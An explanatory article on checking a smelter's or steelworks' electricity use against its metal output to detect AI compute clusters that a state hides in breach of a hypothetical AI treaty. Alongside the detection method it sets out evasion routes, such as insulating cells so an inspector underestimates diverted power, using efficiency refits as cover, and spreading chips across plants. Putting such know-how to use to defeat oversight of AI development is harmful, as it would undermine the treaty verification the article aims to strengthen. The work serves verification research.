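# Industrial output accounting as a check on electricity diverted to AI compute

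## What would the check look for, and why at smelters and steel plants?

Industrial output accounting compares what a plant consumes with what it produces. When the two are closely related, as electricity and metal are in an aluminium smelter, anyone who knows one can estimate the other. A mismatch then means that a figure is wrong or that some of the input went elsewhere. This matters for AI governance because AI computing needs electricity on the scale of heavy industry. A state could try to hide some of that computing by powering it from the supply of a smelter or steel plant, but the plant would then make less metal than expected from the electricity it was billed for.

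A state would hide AI computing to evade an international agreement. Developers train the most capable AI systems on tens of thousands of specialised chips at once, and researchers who worry about such systems have proposed treaties under which states would limit this computing or declare where it takes place. No such treaty is in force. If one were, a signatory could keep back some chips and install them in a disused hall at a smelter. The plant would go on making aluminium, lorries would come and go as before, and the grid operator would see a large industrial customer drawing about as much power as it always had. The chips would then be a hidden cluster, meaning a group of AI chips that the agreement requires the state to declare and that it has not declared. Using the plant's electricity to run them, or for anything else outside its stated production, is a diversion.

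A smelter uses so much electricity that it would be good cover for AI compute. But its electricity use can be checked against its output, because most of the electricity goes into one standard product, which the owner weighs and sells by the tonne. (People in the trade call aluminium "solid electricity".) An office park or a university campus with the same supply would have no such product to weigh.

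Steel plants suit the check for the same reasons as smelters, but less well, so smelters are the better place to begin. An electric arc furnace, which melts scrap or reduced iron with electricity, has a large grid connection and a product its owner weighs, but it works in batches. Integrated steelworks make their iron in coke-fuelled blast furnaces, so electricity is a smaller part of what goes into each tonne.

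### Power, energy and the gap

For example, a smelter with a capacity of 500,000 tonnes a year might draw about 800 megawatts (MW). Megawatts measure power, the rate at which the plant uses electricity, while megawatt-hours (MWh) measure energy, the amount it uses over a period of time. Over the 8,760 hours of a year, the smelter uses about 7.0 million MWh, or 7.0 terawatt-hours (TWh). That is 14.0 MWh per tonne of product, a figure called its specific electricity consumption.

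If the operator supplies 100 MW to a hidden cluster, he can get that power in two ways. He can take it from the potlines, the long rows of electrolytic cells where smelting happens, so that output falls by an eighth while the meter reading stays the same. Or he can keep the potlines at full load and buy another 100 MW, which raises the meter reading by an eighth without changing output.

| | Average draw | Electricity in a year | Aluminium in a year | MWh per tonne |
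|---|---|---|---|---|
| No diversion | 800 MW | 7.01 TWh | 500,000 t | 14.0 |
| Same electricity, less metal | 800 MW | 7.01 TWh | 437,500 t | 16.0 |
| More electricity, same metal | 900 MW | 7.88 TWh | 500,000 t | 15.8 |

An inspector who watched only the electricity would miss the first kind of diversion, and one who watched only the metal would miss the second. Putting the two figures together catches both, because the quantity that matters is the same in each:

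unexplained electricity = metered electricity − (specific electricity consumption × reported output) − declared other loads

For the example, this comes to 876,000 MWh a year whether the operator takes the power from the potlines, buys it in, or does both, with 50 MW from each. The last term is included because plants also use electricity for things other than potlines. A data centre that the owner had declared would drop out of the sum.

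The metal shortfall grows as the diversion continues, from about 170 tonnes after a day to about 1,200 after a week and 62,500 after a year. A day's shortfall would be hard to distinguish from normal variation in a large plant's output, but a year's is as large as the annual output of some small smelters.

The check assumes that the meter covers every power line into the site, that the owner reports output honestly, and that someone knows how much electricity the plant should use per tonne. A state that has decided to break a treaty may well control both the metering and the reported output.

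### How much computing 100 MW would run

Analysts usually measure AI computing capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 70 MW for the chips alone and about 150 MW with their servers and network switches, or 1.5 kW per chip before cooling. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks data centres through satellite images and permits, estimates in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) that a whole facility draws about 1.3 times as much power as its computing equipment. On those figures, 100 MW would run about 51,000 H100s, or 67,000 if cooling took no power.

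Newer chips do more computing per watt. Epoch AI forecast in November 2025 that the most powerful site of 2026, xAI's Colossus 2, would hold 1.4 million H100-equivalents and pass 1 gigawatt (1,000 MW) in February. The site was still slightly short of that power in September 2026, when Epoch's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* ranked it first, at about 946 MW. If 1.4 million H100-equivalents need somewhat over a gigawatt, then 100 MW could run roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents of current hardware.

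So the biggest AI site in operation draws a little more power than the smelter in the example, but less than the biggest smelters. An official of the Aluminum Association, the American trade body, told S&P Global (2026) that a single smelter needs about 11 TWh, which is a steady 1.26 GW over a year.

A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would have matched the leading data centres of mid-2024, on Epoch AI's count, and has about a tenth of the power of the largest site of 2026. Clusters of this size are probably important enough for a treaty to address, and will probably become more so. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold every year. They also expect developers to learn to pool clusters in different places for a single training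 run. If they are right, a state could spread its hidden chips over several plants and take a modest amount of power from each.

### Smelters that have already become data centres

AI chips can run on a smelter's electricity supply, as the scenario requires, and in 2026 American companies were openly converting old smelters for this use.

The site furthest along is Hawesville, Kentucky. Century Aluminum ran a smelter there with a capacity of 252,000 tonnes a year, according to a February 2026 Reuters column by Andy Home, and stopped production in 2022 when energy prices rose. In early 2026 it sold the site to TeraWulf, a bitcoin miner turned data-centre developer. *Heavy industry competes with AI for grid access* (Plautz, 2026) reports that the land came with high-voltage transmission lines, a live substation and about 480 MW of available power. In Data Center Frontier's *TeraWulf’s $19B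 Anthropic Lease Puts Its Brownfield AI Strategy to the Test*, a TeraWulf executive said the site was attractive because the smelter had drawn roughly 480 MW continuously for forty years over five independent lines, and building that again would cost an enormous amount.

The AI company Anthropic has leased the site for 20 years. Of the site's 480 MW, 401 MW will be for computing equipment, with the first part due in late 2027. In August 2026 the developer, TeraWulf, filed its *Energy Plan Submitted to the Kentucky Energy and Environment Cabinet*, which confirms that the data centre will reuse the smelter's transmission lines and that TeraWulf will pay for any upgrades.

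Massena East, in New York State near the Canadian border, has changed in the same way, but more slowly. Alcoa, the largest American aluminium producer, closed the smelter in 2014, and bitcoin miners have used part of the building since 2018. The existing equipment can deliver up to 435 MW, according to *美国制造业最大对手，出现了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relays a Bloomberg report. NYDIG, the company behind the mining, has applied for another 200 MW and wants to turn the whole site into a data centre. In April Alcoa's chief executive said a sale to NYDIG was close, according to Bloomberg's *Alcoa Is Close to a Deal to Sell Smelter Site* (2026). In October Alcoa announced that it would sell part of the land for up to $315 million to a data-centre company it did not name. MarketBeat's *Alcoa Targets 2027 Deal Close, $900 Million in Synergies and Debt Reduction* records that the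 sale had still not closed by December.

Massena East is one of ten properties that Alcoa hopes to sell, though the company says its plans do not depend entirely on data centres. ServerNews' *«Железо» вместо алюминия*, a Russian trade report, describes a gigawatt-scale data-centre park that developers have been building since 2021 on the grounds of Eastalco, a former Alcoa smelter in Maryland.

These cases are limited as evidence for the scenario because a hidden cluster would need a plant that still makes metal. At Hawesville, Massena East and Eastalco, smelting had stopped before the computers came, so nobody had to share power between chips and potlines.

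Warrick in Indiana comes closer. Alcoa still smelts there, has begun talks about selling spare land, and has kept one potline idle for years. Reuters reports that the line could make 54,000 tonnes a year. At 14 MWh a tonne, it would need about 86 MW. That is about as much power as the diversion in the example takes, and it is ordinary for a smelter to have a curtailed line. Nothing suggests that anyone at Warrick is concealing anything.

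Prices also favour data centres over smelters. Alcoa's finance chief said in December 2025 that the company looks for electricity at $30 to $40 per MWh, while data centres pay more than $100, S&P Global reported. SAFE, an American energy-policy think tank, estimates that a new smelter can afford about $40 and that a data centre can still operate normally at about $115, according to 凤凰网. Alcoa and SAFE both want cheaper power for smelters, so their figures deserve some caution. The prices above $100 are better read as what a data centre can afford than what it has to pay, because the price at Hawesville looks a good deal lower. TeraWulf expects a 3 per cent tax on its electricity purchases there to raise about $7 million a year at the full 482 MW. That implies an annual bill of about $233 million, or about $55 per MWh if the site runs at full load round the clock.

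In the running example, 876,000 MWh costs about $35 million a year at $40 per MWh and would be worth about $100 million at $115. A private owner with a cheap long-term contract would therefore have a commercial reason to move power from metal to chips even if no government asked for it. A state would lose the sale of 62,500 tonnes of aluminium, worth just under $190 million a year at the London price of about $3,000 a tonne implied by the Reuters column. Anyone who can afford a 100 MW facility filled with chips, which costs around $3 billion at Epoch AI's typical figure of $30 billion per gigawatt, can also afford that loss.

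### What verification researchers have proposed

Monitoring electricity is an established idea in the literature on AI treaties. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) includes it among ten methods for detecting violations. Inspectors could install measuring devices on the grid, or an intelligence service could obtain grid data by espionage. They would use the electricity reaching a data centre to estimate how much computation it performs, and therefore whether it exceeds the permitted size. Wasil and colleagues accept that such coarse measurements may catch only large violations, and that a violator could evade them by masking the data centre's consumption or putting the data centre inside a power plant.

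A smelter's ordinary electricity use can hide an AI cluster without any further disguise. Like a busy cluster, a smelter draws a large, nearly constant amount of power day and night, so an inspector who sees only the total can tell that a smelter is running but very little else.

Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips from the few factories that make them to the places that house them, rather than rely on finding the buildings. They judge that a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips if it already had the chips. Their summary mentions power draw only as a possible clue to what the chips in a known data centre are doing. An output check would be unnecessary if chip tracking worked perfectly, but it could serve as a backstop for chips that a state acquired before tracking began or that tracking later missed.

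A factory would probably be a more practical place to hide the chips than the seabed, because a technician can easily reach them to do repairs such as reseating a cable. Teague and colleagues studied data centres on the seabed and concluded that these are a hard way to evade a treaty, largely because big training runs need constant hands-on repair. They cite the training of Meta's Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, which was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days.

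They judge it easier to disguise a site as an ordinary industrial building than to hide one underwater or in a mine, because equipment arrives in ordinary shipments, staff attract no notice, and there is little construction to see. This is only a judgement in their conclusion, since all their calculations concern the sea. But the staffing figures from the smelters fit it, because a few dozen newcomers would not stand out in a smelter's workforce. TeraWulf plans about 95 full-time employees of its own for all of Hawesville, plus some from Anthropic. Alcoa's working smelter at Massena, a much smaller plant than the one in the example, employs about 550 people, according to BIC Magazine's *Alcoa Corporation secures long-term energy contract and announces $60M capital investment*.

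Teague and colleagues concede that a disguised data centre, once running, may be easier to detect than an underwater one. One reason is that Epoch AI finds data centres largely by their chillers and cooling towers, and a 100 MW cluster at a smelter would also need a way to shed its heat.

Wasil and colleagues cite a precedent that is close to an output check. Economists have compared China's reported economic growth with its energy consumption and taken the discrepancies as a sign that officials exaggerated the growth. Wasil and colleagues suggest that the same principle could expose unauthorised data centres, but in that passage they do not apply it to a single factory. The comparison should be much more precise there, because a smelter keeps making aluminium, while a national economy can grow and use less energy by shifting from steel to services.

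Even so, public figures alone would reveal little about whether a plant was diverting power. Hawesville's 480 MW and 252,000 tonnes work out at 16.7 MWh a tonne. The working smelter at Massena has a 240 MW contract and a capacity of 130,000 tonnes, which gives 16.2. Both figures are higher than the 16.0 for the example smelter with an eighth of its power diverted, yet nobody suspects either plant of hiding a cluster. Older equipment, other loads on the site, or contracted power that the plant does not always draw may account for some of the difference. An inspector who applied a textbook 14 MWh a tonne to every smelter would accuse honest ones, so he needs to know how much power each plant uses, and how steadily.

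## How closely does a smelter's electricity use follow its aluminium output?

Electricity use in any one smelter should follow output to within a few per cent, because the metal a cell makes depends on the electric charge that passes through it. Smelters differ from each other by much more. The difference in MWh per tonne between an efficient Chinese plant and an old American one can be larger than the change a 100 MW diversion would cause in the example smelter's figure.

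### How a cell turns alumina into metal

Smelters start from alumina, a white powder of aluminium oxide that refineries extract from bauxite ore. A coke-fired furnace can separate iron from the oxygen in its ore, but aluminium bonds to oxygen too strongly for this to work, so smelters use electricity. Pure alumina melts only above 2,000 °C, so in the Hall–Héroult process, which nearly all smelters use, operators dissolve it in cryolite, a fluoride salt that is liquid at about 960 °C.

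Each cell is a shallow steel box with a lining of carbon and insulating brick. Carbon blocks called anodes hang into the molten salt from above. A modern cell has between 16 and 56 of them, according to Wong, Larkin and colleagues (2025), in *Optimisation of Power Modulation for Hall-Héroult Cells*, a modelling study by the University of New South Wales and the smelting company Emirates Global Aluminium. A pool of molten aluminium lies at the bottom of the cell. Current enters through the anodes, crosses a few centimetres of molten salt and leaves through the metal. On the way it does two things:

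- At the surface of the metal pool, each aluminium ion takes up three electrons and becomes metal.
- At the anodes, oxygen combines with the carbon and escapes as carbon dioxide, so the anodes burn away and the crew has to keep replacing them.

The overall reaction is 2 Al₂O₃ + 3 C → 4 Al + 3 CO₂. Automatic feeders replenish the alumina, and about once a day a crew siphons off the aluminium and takes it to the casthouse to be cast into ingots or billets.

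A single cell needs only about 4 volts but hundreds of thousands of amperes. Smelters connect the cells in series to form a potline, so the same current passes through every cell. *Thermal-Mass Coupled Modeling and Optimal Scheduling of Aluminum Smelting Loads* (Shen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models a modern potline with 280 cells at 500 kiloamperes (kA). It draws 553 MW, about two-thirds as much as the example smelter.

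### From electric charge to kilowatt-hours

Faraday's law of electrolysis fixes the charge needed to make a kilogram of aluminium, whatever the cell design. A kilogram contains 37.06 moles of atoms, and each atom needs three electrons. A mole of electrons carries 96,485 coulombs, so the charge is 37.06 × 3 × 96,485, or about 10.73 million coulombs. That is 2.98 kiloampere-hours (kAh).

Real cells make slightly less metal than this, mostly because some of the aluminium dissolves back into the salt and turns into oxide again. Engineers call the share that survives the current efficiency. Since energy is charge multiplied by voltage,

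kWh per kilogram = cell voltage × 2.98 ÷ current efficiency

A cell running at 4.1 volts with a current efficiency of 94 per cent uses 13.0 MWh per tonne of aluminium. The cell that Shen and colleagues model runs at 3.95 volts with an efficiency of 93 per cent, and uses 12.7 MWh per tonne.

The voltage cannot vary much either. In the same model, 2.16 volts of the total stay the same whatever the current, and most of that drives the chemical reaction. The other 1.79 volts come from electrical resistance, mainly in the molten salt and the carbon, and change in proportion to the current.

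These figures are for direct current at the cell, and the plant's meter shows more. Rectifiers, which convert the grid's alternating current, might lose 2 per cent, which raises 13.0 to 13.3. Fume extraction, pumps and compressors add 0.3, making 13.6, and the casthouse, the anode plant and the rest of the site add another 0.4, making 14.0. These additions are round numbers chosen for illustration, but they make 14.0 a sensible figure for a modern smelter with one meter for the whole site.

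The same plant could therefore correctly publish 13.0, 13.6 or 14.0. The International Aluminium Institute's *Primary Aluminium Smelting Energy Intensity*, the industry's main statistical series, has two versions. The direct-current version covers only the cells. The alternating-current version adds the rectifiers and normal auxiliaries such as pollution control, up to the point where the metal leaves the cell, but excludes casting and anode-making. An inspector who compared the example smelter's site meter with a direct-current standard would find 57 MW of unexplained electricity, all of it due to the difference in definitions.

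### How much smelters differ from each other

The International Aluminium Institute collects its figures from companies that report voluntarily, and it generally publishes only regional totals so that no single company can be identified. Some producers, including those in Iran and North Korea, do not report their energy intensity. An inspector could use the figures to see what is normal for a region, but not to check an individual plant.

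China matters most because it made about 59 per cent of the world's aluminium in 2022. S&P Global puts Chinese output in 2023 at 41.59 million tonnes and the electricity used to make it at 559.4 TWh, or 13.45 MWh a tonne. This is exactly the threshold used in the government's electricity tariff in 2023. The electricity figure may have been calculated by multiplying the tonnage by that threshold, in which case it is not evidence of how much electricity the smelters used.

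In 2022 the government set a benchmark of 13.0 MWh per tonne of liquid aluminium for good plants and a baseline of 13.35 for acceptable ones. According to S&P Global (2022), 10 per cent of capacity did better than the benchmark and 20 per cent did worse than the baseline. The remaining 70 per cent fell between the two, which differ by less than 3 per cent. A national standard, *GB 21346-2022* (2022), specifies which electricity a smelter has to count, so these plants should at least be using the same definition.

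Outside China the range is wider. The Tiwai Point smelter in New Zealand draws 572 MW, according to *The Tiwai Point smelter demand response in winter 2024*, an article by the Electricity Authority, the country's regulator. Argus Media's *Rio Tinto Al output cut lifts New Zealand power supply* (2025) gives its capacity as 335,000 tonnes a year, which works out to 15.0 MWh a tonne at full output.

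| Plant or threshold | MWh per tonne | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Model potline of Shen and colleagues | 12.7 | Cells only, direct current |
| Chinese benchmark | 13.0 | Liquid metal, alternating current |
| Chinese baseline | 13.35 | Liquid metal, alternating current |
| Example smelter | 14.0 | Whole site |
| Tiwai Point | 15.0 | Site load and capacity |
| Massena | 16.2 | Contracted power and capacity |
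| Hawesville | 16.7 | Available power and capacity |

Where the definitions match, much of the spread probably comes from the age and design of the cells, which an owner can change only slowly and at great expense. A plant that used 15 MWh a tonne last year should therefore use about 15 this year.

Chinese smelters already work under a form of output accounting, because the price they pay for power depends on how many MWh they use per tonne of aluminium. According to *development and reform commission issued a document improve the ladder electricity price*, from the metals-data company SMM, the tariff notice lowered the threshold for higher prices to 13.3 MWh a tonne from 2025. The price rises by 0.01 yuan per kWh for every 20 kWh a tonne above the threshold. Twenty kWh is 0.15 per cent of the threshold, so the rule depends on very exact metering.

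If a smelter at the threshold diverted an eighth of its electricity to a hidden cluster and reported it as smelting, its electricity use per tonne of aluminium would rise to 15.2 MWh. If the surcharge has no cap, it would add 0.95 yuan to the cost of each kWh, or about $130 per MWh, several times what smelters usually hope to pay for power. To avoid the surcharge, a private owner would need either the state's help or false output figures. The tariff also gives every inefficient smelter a reason to exaggerate its output, whether or not it is hiding chips.

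### What changes inside one smelter

According to the formula, a smelter needs about 2.4 per cent more electricity per tonne of aluminium if its cell voltage rises by 0.1 volts. It needs about 1.1 per cent more if its current efficiency falls by one percentage point.

Electricity use per tonne of aluminium rises slowly as cells age, because the carbon lining soaks up salt and cracks, which increases its resistance. Operators reline cells a few at a time over several years, so the average age of the cells in a potline usually changes little from one month to the next.

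Restarts raise electricity use per tonne more abruptly. A cold cell needs a lot of electricity before it makes any metal, and it runs inefficiently for its first weeks. When a whole potline restarts at once, the plant's MWh per tonne can stay high for months even if no electricity is being diverted.

Raising the current also increases the energy used per tonne, because part of each cell's voltage rises with the current. If the operator of Shen and colleagues' potline raised the current by 10 per cent and changed nothing else, each cell would need 4.13 volts and the energy per tonne would rise by 4.5 per cent. An inspector can correct for this if they have the record of the current, which any smelter keeps.

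Casting and anode-making affect a smelter's electricity use per tonne of aluminium even when the cells perform the same. Anode baking furnaces mostly burn gas, but the presses and mixers run on electricity, so a smelter that started buying its anodes would seem to become more efficient. A casthouse can also melt scrap along with the smelter's own metal, so that the site ships more tonnes than the cells produced. It is safer to count the liquid metal as it leaves the cells.

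Together these causes might change an established smelter's electricity use per tonne by 2 or 3 per cent over several months, though this is a judgement based on the formula and only records from real plants could confirm it. A diversion of 100 MW would raise the example smelter's apparent use from 14.0 to 16.0 MWh per tonne, or by 14 per cent. Bad cells could account for that only if their average voltage rose by about 0.6 volts or their current efficiency fell from 94 to about 82 per cent. Shen and colleagues treat 91 to 95 per cent as the normal range, so an operator who claimed 82 per cent would have to explain why the plant had not been shut for repairs.

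Efficiency gains are harder to account for than efficiency losses. If the owner of the example smelter refitted its cells and cut consumption from 14.0 to 13.5 MWh per tonne, that would free 250,000 MWh a year, enough to supply a steady 29 MW. The owner could use that power to run chips, and the site's total electricity use and aluminium output would be the same as the year before.

Refits on this scale are official policy in China. The aluminium industry development plan, *铝产业高质量发展实施方案（2025—2027年）*, sets a target of more than 30 per cent of capacity at or above the energy-efficiency benchmark by 2027, with plants below the baseline level upgraded or closed. An inspector who relied on electricity-use figures from 2022 could miss a small compute cluster at many sites.

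### Why an operator cannot simply turn the power down

About half of the electricity a cell uses is lost as heat. According to Wong and colleagues, the reaction, together with dissolving and warming the raw materials, takes 6.6 kWh per kilogram of aluminium. Shen and colleagues' cell uses 12.7 kWh per kilogram, so about 6 kWh escapes through the walls and the top.

The cell needs this heat to keep its salt liquid. Shen and colleagues give a safe range of roughly 950 to 970 °C, with the salt only 5 to 15 °C above its freezing point. A crust of frozen cryolite, called the ledge, lines the side walls and protects them from the corrosive liquid. If the cell gets too hot, the ledge melts and the salt attacks the wall, but if it gets too cold, the ledge grows inwards and the whole cell may freeze. Because the cells are in series, a single frozen cell can shut down the potline, and Shen and colleagues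 cite restart costs of tens of millions of dollars.

In their model, cutting a potline's power by 5 per cent brings the cells to their lower temperature limit in about six hours if the operator does not compensate. They have not yet checked the model against measurements from a real smelter. Operators have been cautious. In early field tests, Alcoa offered the grid an adjustment of only 2 to 4 per cent. According to industrial studies, changes of 10 to 30 per cent in the current are physically possible but hard to manage reliably. Wong and colleagues mention early trials in which poor heat control let cryolite freeze on the cell floor, making the cells unstable and less efficient.

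Wong and colleagues also tested how much a cell's power can vary between day and night. Their 425 kA cell could alternate between 12 hours at 20 per cent above its usual power and 12 hours at 20 per cent below, but they found no workable schedule at 25 per cent. The limit came from the hours of extra power, when the ledge melted almost to its minimum thickness. It therefore matters less for a smelter that permanently diverted power, which would instead have to keep its cells warm.

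### What 100 MW costs in metal

The example smelter's loss of 62,500 tonnes a year assumes 14.0 MWh a tonne. The loss would be 66,000 tonnes at the Chinese threshold of 13.3 MWh and 58,000 at Tiwai Point's 15.0. The sources give no better central figure than 14.0, so the example keeps it. How the operator frees the power matters more than this choice of figure.

The simplest way to free power is to switch off some of the cells. The crew can route the current around a cell, and the rest of the potline keeps running at the same current and a lower total voltage. The example smelter would have about 366 cells of the size that Shen and colleagues model, and switching off 46 of them would free roughly an eighth of the power and cut metal output by the same fraction. Shen and colleagues put the loss from an unrecoverable freeze at 3 million yuan a cell, so ruining all 46 would cost about $19 million.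 Draining the cells first should reduce that cost.

The operator could also keep every cell running and lower the current. Voltage then falls too, so power falls faster than output. In Shen and colleagues' cell, going from 500 kA to 456 kA cuts power by an eighth but metal output by only 9 per cent. Each cell would then produce about a sixth less heat, so the operator would have to retain more heat with insulation, thicker covering on the anodes or adjustable heat exchangers.

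If he could not do that, he would have to generate the missing heat by raising the anodes. This widens the gap between anode and metal, which increases the resistance, so the same current needs a higher voltage and produces more heat. To save an eighth of the power while keeping the heat constant, he would have to cut the current to about 380 kA, and metal output would fall by 24 per cent.

| How the operator frees an eighth of the power | Metal lost in a year | MWh per tonne afterwards | Diversion an inspector would infer at 14.0 |
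|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers the current and insulates the cells | 44,000 t | 15.4 | 71 MW |
| Switches off an eighth of the cells | 62,500 t | 16.0 | 100 MW |
| Lowers the current and raises the anodes | 120,000 t | 18.4 | 192 MW |

These figures are rough because they combine Shen and colleagues' cell with Wong and colleagues' 6.6 kWh and assume that current efficiency stays at 93 per cent. But they show that an inspector who relies on a fixed 14.0 MWh a tonne can overestimate or underestimate a diversion. A careful operator would choose to insulate, and the inspector would then miss nearly a third of the diverted power.

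The remedy is to take measurements at the potline itself. Metal output in tonnes per hour equals the current in millions of amperes, multiplied by the number of working cells and the current efficiency, then divided by 2.98. This gives 43.7 tonnes an hour for Shen and colleagues' potline, and the calculation does not require the voltage. Current multiplied by the voltage across the whole line gives the power used for smelting, which the inspector can subtract from the site meter reading. Both the current and voltage readings come from the operator's own instruments.

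### What happened when smelters did cut their power

The aluminium company TRIMET has gone furthest in rapidly changing a smelter's electricity use, at its plant in Essen, Germany. It has run 120 of the site's 360 cells flexibly since May 2019, according to NRW.Energy4Climate's *Flexible electrolysis process for aluminium by TRIMET*. TRIMET explains in *New process control system METRICS®* that controllable heat exchangers on the cells keep their energy balance steady while the load shifts. When trial operation began, AlCircle's *Trimet Aluminium starts trial operation of its ‘virtual battery’* reported that the converted cells could take 25 per cent more or less electricity for up to 48 hours, or none for an hour, without interrupting production.

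AlCircle gives the size of this "virtual battery" as about 2,000 MWh, while Eurometaux's *Turning aluminium production into a “virtual battery”* gives 1,120 MWh. The converted cells normally draw about 90 MW, and changing that by 25 per cent for 48 hours comes to 1,080 MWh in one direction, or 2,160 MWh between the lowest and highest settings, so the two sources may well be describing the same equipment.

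Even when production is "uninterrupted", a flexible smelter makes less metal while the current is low, because output depends on current under Faraday's law. Sandbag (2024), a climate think tank, estimates that a smelter that saves 36.3 MWh during a one-hour cut and cannot catch up afterwards loses 2.4 tonnes of aluminium, or one tonne for every 15 MWh. At Essen, hours of extra power can make up for hours of reduced power, so the changes should largely cancel out over a month. A hidden AI cluster would draw power all month, leaving the smelter no extra power with which to catch up. Heat exchangers like TRIMET's could still help the cluster's owner by keeping the cells warm at a permanently lower current.

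Tiwai Point is much closer to the scenario, because the smelter used much less power for about a year. New Zealand was short of rain and gas in the winter of 2024, and the generating company Meridian had a contract that let it pay the smelter to use less electricity. Meridian called for a cut of 50 MW on 22 June. It exercised the largest option, for 185 MW, on 21 July, according to BusinessDesk's *Meridian and NZAS agree 50MW reduction for winter 2025* (2025). The Electricity Authority dates the full 185 MW cut from 19 August, so the smelter apparently took about four weeks to reduce its load by that much. On 23 August the cut reached 205 MW, or 36 per cent of the plant's load.

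The smelter evidently could not make a cut that deep and that long by lowering the current alone. Argus Media's *Lower Rio Tinto Al output cuts New Zealand power demand* (2025) reports that many of the potlines stayed off until late September and then restarted at a reduced level. The Electricity Authority estimates that the smelter saved 330 GWh between 10 June and 30 September.

Rio Tinto's production figures almost certainly understate the fall in the smelter's output, because its ownership share changed. Argus Media reports that Rio Tinto, which runs the smelter, produced 257,000 tonnes there in the year to June 2025, against 264,000 the year before. The plant's output must have fallen by more than 7,000 tonnes, since a third of it stood idle for part of the year. Rio Tinto's stake rose from 79 to 100 per cent in November 2024, and the company seems to have counted only its own share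 of the metal. If 264,000 tonnes was 79 per cent, the whole plant made about 334,000 tonnes in the earlier year, which is almost exactly its capacity.

The same correction puts the later year's output between 257,000 and 280,000 tonnes, so the real fall was between 54,000 and 77,000 tonnes. At 15 MWh a tonne, the smelter should have used 0.8 to 1.2 TWh less electricity.

Argus Media reports that the cut freed up 500 GWh of electricity, which would account for only 33,000 tonnes of aluminium. Judging by the dates, the smelter seems to have saved more. If it saved 330 GWh by the end of September, then steadily increased its electricity use until it was 50 MW below normal in early March, and stayed at that level until the end of June, it saved about 950 GWh in total. That would account for 63,000 tonnes, well within the range. The 500 GWh figure may cover only part of the year or only one of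 the smelter's contracts.

This case happens to be almost the running example at full scale. Tiwai Point used an average of a little over 100 MW less electricity for a year and produced roughly 60,000 tonnes less aluminium. The two figures agree quite well once they are defined correctly, but the published totals were wrong by a factor of two for electricity and about eight for metal, even though nobody was trying to deceive anyone. An analyst working from press reports might easily have made both errors, which an inspector with access to the potlines would have avoided.

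Tiwai Point was also slow to recover. After the 2024 cuts, the Electricity Authority did not expect full output until mid-April 2025. Before then, Meridian and the smelter agreed on a further cut of 50 MW, from 10 March to 31 August 2025, and allowed 86 days afterwards to bring the power back up. An operator who had switched off cells to power a hidden cluster could not restore normal output in the few days between the announcement and start of an inspection.

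## Does the check work for steel?

At a mill with an electric arc furnace, electricity use per tonne varies far more than at a smelter, but a 100 MW cluster would still stand out because it would use more electricity than the furnace. At an integrated steelworks, an operator could divert 100 MW to a cluster much more easily, and an inspector who knew only the tonnage of steel would be unlikely to notice.

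No law like Faraday's ties electricity to output in steelmaking, where electricity mostly melts metal or turns motors. Coal, gas and oxygen can also supply heat, so two plants that divert no electricity can use very different amounts of it to make the same steel.

### The two routes to steel

Most steel starts as iron ore. An integrated steelworks bakes coal into coke and feeds the coke and ore into the top of a blast furnace. Carbon from the coke removes the oxygen from the ore, and liquid iron collects at the bottom. This "hot metal" is about 4 per cent carbon, too much for steel, so a second vessel, the basic oxygen furnace, blows oxygen into it to burn most of the carbon away. The burning carbon keeps the metal hot without electric heating. The works needs electricity mainly for fans, pumps, rolling mills and the plant that separates oxygen from air.

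An electric arc furnace usually starts from scrap, which is already metal. The crew tips scrap into the furnace, lowers graphite electrodes towards it and strikes an arc that melts it. Each batch is called a heat. Some mills also add direct-reduced iron, which is made by using natural gas or hydrogen to remove the oxygen from iron ore without melting it.

According to *Energy use in the steel industry*, a 2026 fact sheet from the trade body worldsteel, electricity provides 50 to 70 per cent of the energy at a mill that melts only scrap. At an integrated works, electricity provides 10 to 15 per cent and coal provides 70 to 80 per cent. Electric arc furnaces made 29 per cent of the world's steel in 2023, so integrated works produce more of the world's steel.

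### How much electricity an arc furnace needs

Melting a tonne of steel and heating it to about 1,600 °C takes roughly 380 kWh. Furnaces also lose heat and melt impurities, which takes more energy, but burners and oxygen supply part of the total, so the electricity used can be above or below 380 kWh.

The widest survey is in the European Commission's *Iron and Steel Production* (2012), a reference document for regulators. It gives a range of 404 to 748 kWh per tonne of liquid steel, including stainless, from mills that made nearly half of the EU's arc-furnace steel in 2004. The figures are old, and experts began to review the document only in March 2026, according to the Commission's *BREF News* (2026).

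*Feature Engineering to Embed Process Knowledge* (Zhuo, Al-Harbi and Pistorius, 2024) reports an average of about 440 kWh for American furnaces. Primetals, which builds furnaces, gives 290 to 300 kWh for a design that preheats the scrap with the furnace's exhaust gas, though these are a seller's expected figures. A reasonable middle value for an ordinary scrap-fed furnace is 450 kWh, or 0.45 MWh.

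Zhuo and colleagues reproduce an equation from a large EU research project that estimates how much each feature of a heat adds or saves. These are some of its results for changes of a realistic size:

| Change, per tonne of steel | Effect on electricity |
|---|---|
| 50 kg more scrap, because the scrap is dirtier | +45 kWh |
| 20 kg more lime and similar additives | +32 kWh |
| Half a tonne of cold direct-reduced iron | +40 kWh |
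| 0.3 tonnes of liquid hot metal | −90 kWh |
| 10 cubic metres more oxygen | −43 kWh |
| 5 cubic metres more natural gas in the burners | −40 kWh |
| 20 minutes longer from one heat to the next | +17 kWh |

Dirty scrap takes more electricity to melt because the furnace has to heat rust and soil as well as steel. Direct-reduced iron also takes more because it contains leftover rock and some unreduced ore. A slow batch loses more heat through the furnace walls. Hot metal saves electricity because it arrives molten. Direct-reduced iron saves some too if the mill charges it while it is still hot from the reduction plant, since iron at 600 °C holds roughly 100 kWh of heat per tonne.

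Together, dirtier scrap, half a tonne of cold direct-reduced iron and slower heats would raise the electricity a furnace needs from a normal 450 kWh to about 550. The same furnace would need less than 320 with hot metal and extra oxygen. An inspector therefore has to know what went into the furnace as well as what came out.

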